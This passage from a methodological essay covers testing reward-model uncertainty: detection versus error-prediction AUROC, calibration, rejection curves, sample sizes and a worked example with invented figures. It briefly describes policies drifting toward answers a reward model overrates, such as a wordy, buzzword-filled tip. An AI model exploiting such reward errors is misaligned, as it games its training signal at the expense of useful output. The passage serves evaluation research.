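| Accuracy after dropping uncertain pairs | Error prediction | No change on average |
| Calibration error | Match between probabilities and outcomes | Zero, if the model always says 50% |
| Rates of confident true and confident false rankings | Error prediction | Right and wrong rankings are equally likely to be confident |

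Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is the only measure in the table that requires no probabilities or uncertainty.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random item from one group has higher uncertainty than a random item from another, with ties counting as half. For detection, the groups are unfamiliar and familiar inputs. For error prediction, they are pairs the reward model ranks wrongly and pairs it ranks correctly. Testers should state which groups they used, because the same uncertainty estimate can have a high AUROC for detection and a low one for error prediction.

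*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) tested whether disagreement among an ensemble of preference models is a sign of error, using a synthetic judge in place of human annotators. Their results support this, but disagreement can be informative and still miss many errors. If its AUROC for detecting errors were 0.7, for example, a randomly chosen wrong ranking would have less disagreement than a randomly chosen right one about 30% of the time.

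AUROC for detection also doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs and 10% of familiar ones. If only 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, 10,000 inputs will produce 90 correct flags and 990 false ones, so about 8% of the flags will be correct. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends adding a measure based on precision, the share of flags that are correct.

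Testers usually remove the most uncertain items first and plot the accuracy of the rest against the share removed, called the rejection rate. The benchmark of uncertainty methods in *probly* (2026) averages accuracy over all rejection rates from zero to nearly 100%. Developers are unlikely to discard most of their data, so low rejection rates matter more. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) concentrates on rates of 1 to 15% for this reason, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports a reward model's accuracy at rates of 0 to 30%.

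The curve needs to be compared with random dropping and with a single model's own confidence. The second comparison matters because *probly* found that a single model was highly competitive with more elaborate methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An ensemble of three takes about three times as much computation to run as a single model, so it should at least beat one of its members.

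To measure calibration error on preference pairs, the tester groups predictions by their stated probability, finds the gap between that probability and how often the outcome occurred in each group, and averages the gaps. But preference datasets usually list the better answer first, so the outcome "first answer preferred" is true every time. *RewardUQ* corrects for this by including each pair in both orders.

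Suppose a model gives the listed winner a probability of 80% in 80 pairs and 20% in another 20. It is 80% confident in all 100 of its rankings and right in 80 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the tester uses only the listed order, the observed win rate is 100% in both groups and the calibration error is 32 points. If the tester uses both orders, the error is zero. But a model that always gives 50% also has an error of zero, so calibration error means little without accuracy.

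### Count confident rankings, right and wrong

*RewardUQ* counts a model's ranking of a pair as confident when the two score ranges do not overlap. The confident true rate is the share of all pairs that the model ranks confidently and correctly, and the confident false rate is the share it ranks confidently but wrongly. The confident false rate matters more to a developer who wants to trust a score when its uncertainty is low.

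Both rates depend on how wide the ranges are. *RewardUQ* sets the ranges by adding and subtracting a multiple of the estimated uncertainty. The multiple is 2 for an ensemble of heads and 0.5 for a Bayesian method that estimates the uncertainty in a single head's weights. A larger multiple lowers both rates, so testers should fix it on separate, familiar data before looking at any results on unfamiliar data.

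A test should also report the share of right rankings and the share of wrong rankings in which the model is confident, not only a combined score like *RewardUQ*'s. The paper's appendix compares two invented models, each with 100 right rankings and 10 wrong ones. The first is confident in 40 of the right rankings and 2 of the wrong ones, and the second in 70 and 5. The simplest version of the score subtracts the share for wrong rankings from the share for right ones, so both models get 0.2 (0.4 − 0.2 and 0.7 − 0.5), but the second makes more than twice as many confident errors. *RewardUQ*'s main comparison uses a version that also gives some weight to overall accuracy.

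### Vary the base model

That comparison covered four ways of estimating uncertainty: an ensemble of heads, an ensemble of adapters (small sets of added weights), randomly switching off parts of a network, and the Bayesian method. No method was consistently the best. The size of the underlying language model and its starting point affected the results most.

The researchers started from either Qwen3, a general language model with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or a version of Qwen3 already trained as a reward model. Starting from the reward model gave better results, especially for methods that freeze the language model and train only the parts added on top of it. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The existing reward models were trained on about 26 million preference pairs, so their advantage may come as much from the amount of data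 as from the kind of training.

These results come from RewardBench alone, and the researchers did not train any policies. But they are a good reason not to compare two uncertainty methods that use different base models. A tester could build eight reward models, one for each combination of two methods, two starting points and two sizes. If the difference in uncertainty between hard and easy products depends mainly on the starting point, crediting the method would be a mistake.

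A test with two base models can also check whether uncertainty reflects a model's own knowledge or only the general difficulty of a question. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* used two 12-billion-parameter models with different pre-training data and selected trivia questions that only one of them had answered correctly.

| Average predicted chance of knowing the answer | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
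|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher figures to the questions it could answer. If the predictions reflected only difficulty, both models would have given higher figures to the same set of questions. But the differences are only about 6 points, so difficulty or other features of the questions may still explain most of the predictions.

The same check would work with two reward models. But on hard products, a model that guesses will rank half the pairs correctly, so the tester should select problems on which one reward model rejects several different wrong answers and the other does not. If each reward model were less uncertain on the problems that only it could judge, that would be strong evidence for Lou and colleagues' interpretation.

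### Use enough pairs

The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 9.8 points with 100 pairs, 4.9 points with 400 and 2.5 points with 1,600. So 400 pairs are enough to distinguish guessing from an accuracy of 60%, but not from 52%. The margin is wider, about 7 points, for the difference in accuracy between two separate groups of 400.

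The number of errors also matters. At 50% accuracy, 400 pairs contain about 200 errors, and an AUROC near 0.5 for predicting those errors has a margin of error of about 0.06. At 95% accuracy, the same number of pairs contains only about 20 errors, and the margin is about 0.13. To measure error prediction on easy products as precisely as on hard ones, a tester would need roughly 2,000 easy pairs.

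Three wrong answers to the same product give three pairs, but these are not independent, because a model that can identify the correct product will probably reject all three. Counting products is therefore safer than counting pairs. Using the same products in the hard, prose, repetition and answer-supplied groups also helps, because the tester can compare the model's results on each product across groups.

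A more informative test would repeat the training with several random seeds to show how much of the result was due to chance. Adding more items wouldn't show this, because even a million pairs would only measure one trained ensemble very precisely, and a second training run could behave differently.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A tester gives a reward model 400 new ordinary questions, 400 long but easy multiplication problems and 400 hard ones, each with one right and one wrong answer. To keep the calculation simple, the example treats uncertainty as either high or low.

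| Group | Accuracy | Errors | Pairs with high uncertainty | Errors with high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 80% | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Easy products | 95% | 20 | 360 | 18 |
| Hard products | 55% | 180 | 360 | 162 |
| All | 76.7% | 280 | 760 | 188 |

Uncertainty separates arithmetic from ordinary questions very well. It is high on 90% of the products and 10% of the ordinary questions. A randomly chosen product has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ordinary question 81% of the time, and the two tie 18% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win, the AUROC for detection is 0.90.

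The reward model's uncertainty hardly predicts its errors. Uncertainty is high on 188 of the 280 wrong rankings (67%) and on 572 of the 920 right ones (62%), so the AUROC for errors is 0.52. Among the products alone, the AUROC is exactly 0.50. The reward model is just as uncertain about easy products as about hard ones, although it makes nine times as many errors on the hard ones.

Dropping every pair with high uncertainty discards almost two-thirds of the data and leaves 440 pairs, of which the reward model ranks 348 correctly. This raises accuracy from 76.7% to 79.1%. Dropping only the hard products would have discarded half as many pairs and raised accuracy to 87.5%.

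If low uncertainty counts as confidence, the confident true rate is 29.0% and the confident false rate is 7.7%. Most of the gap exists because most rankings are correct overall. Flagging the same number of pairs as confident at random would have given 28.1% and 8.6%.

This result depends on the easy products. Without them, the test would have 800 pairs and the reward model's overall accuracy would be 67.5%. Dropping the pairs with high uncertainty would raise accuracy to 77.5%, and the AUROC for predicting errors from uncertainty would be 0.61. The uncertainty would appear to identify errors, but only because it identifies numbers and the reward model happens to be bad at the numbers in the test.

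### Add natural shifts

Arithmetic can show why uncertainty rises, but developers also need to know how uncertainty behaves on text they are likely to encounter. The test should therefore include other languages, specialist fields and answers from a policy trained against the reward model. Sun and colleagues used languages and specialist fields but reported only the average uncertainty on each dataset. The test should also label pairs of answers, so that the tester can calculate the same measures as for arithmetic.

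To test a reward model on another language, a tester can translate existing preference pairs and have speakers of that language check that the original preference still holds. Translating the prompts and answers separately shows which change raises the model's uncertainty. For law or medicine, experts need to judge the answers. In both cases, the familiar pairs used for comparison should be similar in length and difficulty to the new ones, for the same reason that hard multiplication problems need to be compared with easy ones.

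In two studies from other areas, dropping uncertain predictions helped less when the data shifted. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* found that dropping a few uncertain items gave consistent improvements on familiar data, but smaller and less stable ones under shifts of language and domain. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that analyse images of the Earth. As the shift became more severe, the benefit of dropping the least confident 10% of predictions fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models it became negative. If reward models behave the same way, their uncertainty would help least where developers need it most. A tester can check this by plotting the benefit of dropping the least confident 10% of pairs against the severity of the shift.

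The policy's answers are the most important natural shift, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. A tester could save the policy at several stages of training and have each saved version write eight answers to each of 400 new prompts. Annotators would compare the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the other seven. If the reward model stays reliable, the highest-scoring answer should usually win. If it begins to lose, the tester can check whether uncertainty was high on the pairs it lost.

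Near ties should not count as errors. Formenti and colleagues count a ranking as an error only if the true preference differs from 50% by more than a chosen margin. With ten annotators per pair, a tester could keep only the pairs on which at least eight agree. Three stages of training would then require 12,000 judgements, so generated arithmetic is attractive for everything that doesn't need natural text.

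Searching for pairs with high disagreement would take less work. Formenti and colleagues trained language models to do this, and they found more errors than untrained models. But a search guided by disagreement will tend to miss errors that all members of the ensemble share, so it can't show how often low uncertainty is misleading. To measure that, the tester has to label a random sample of pairs, including those on which the ensemble agrees.

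Testers should also record whether the reward model overrates or underrates an answer, since a single overestimate can distort training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy writes four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a concise, useful answer 8 points and a wordy one full of buzzwords 20. The training method subtracts the group's average, 9, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. The useful answer gets −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66, so training discourages the useful answer and strongly encourages the wordy one.

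Pan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range for each reward, and they use held-out ratings to adjust the ranges so that, say, 90% contain the true rating. The guarantee depends on new answers coming from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which stops being true as the policy changes. Another simple test would therefore be to set the ranges to 90% on familiar data, then count how many contain the true rating at each stage of the policy's training.

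With results from enough reward models, a tester could measure whether the arithmetic is a useful substitute for natural text. The tester would calculate each model's AUROC for errors on the arithmetic and on each natural shift, then correlate the two across models. With ten reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with twenty, about 0.44. The eight reward models from the comparison of methods and base models would be too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship.
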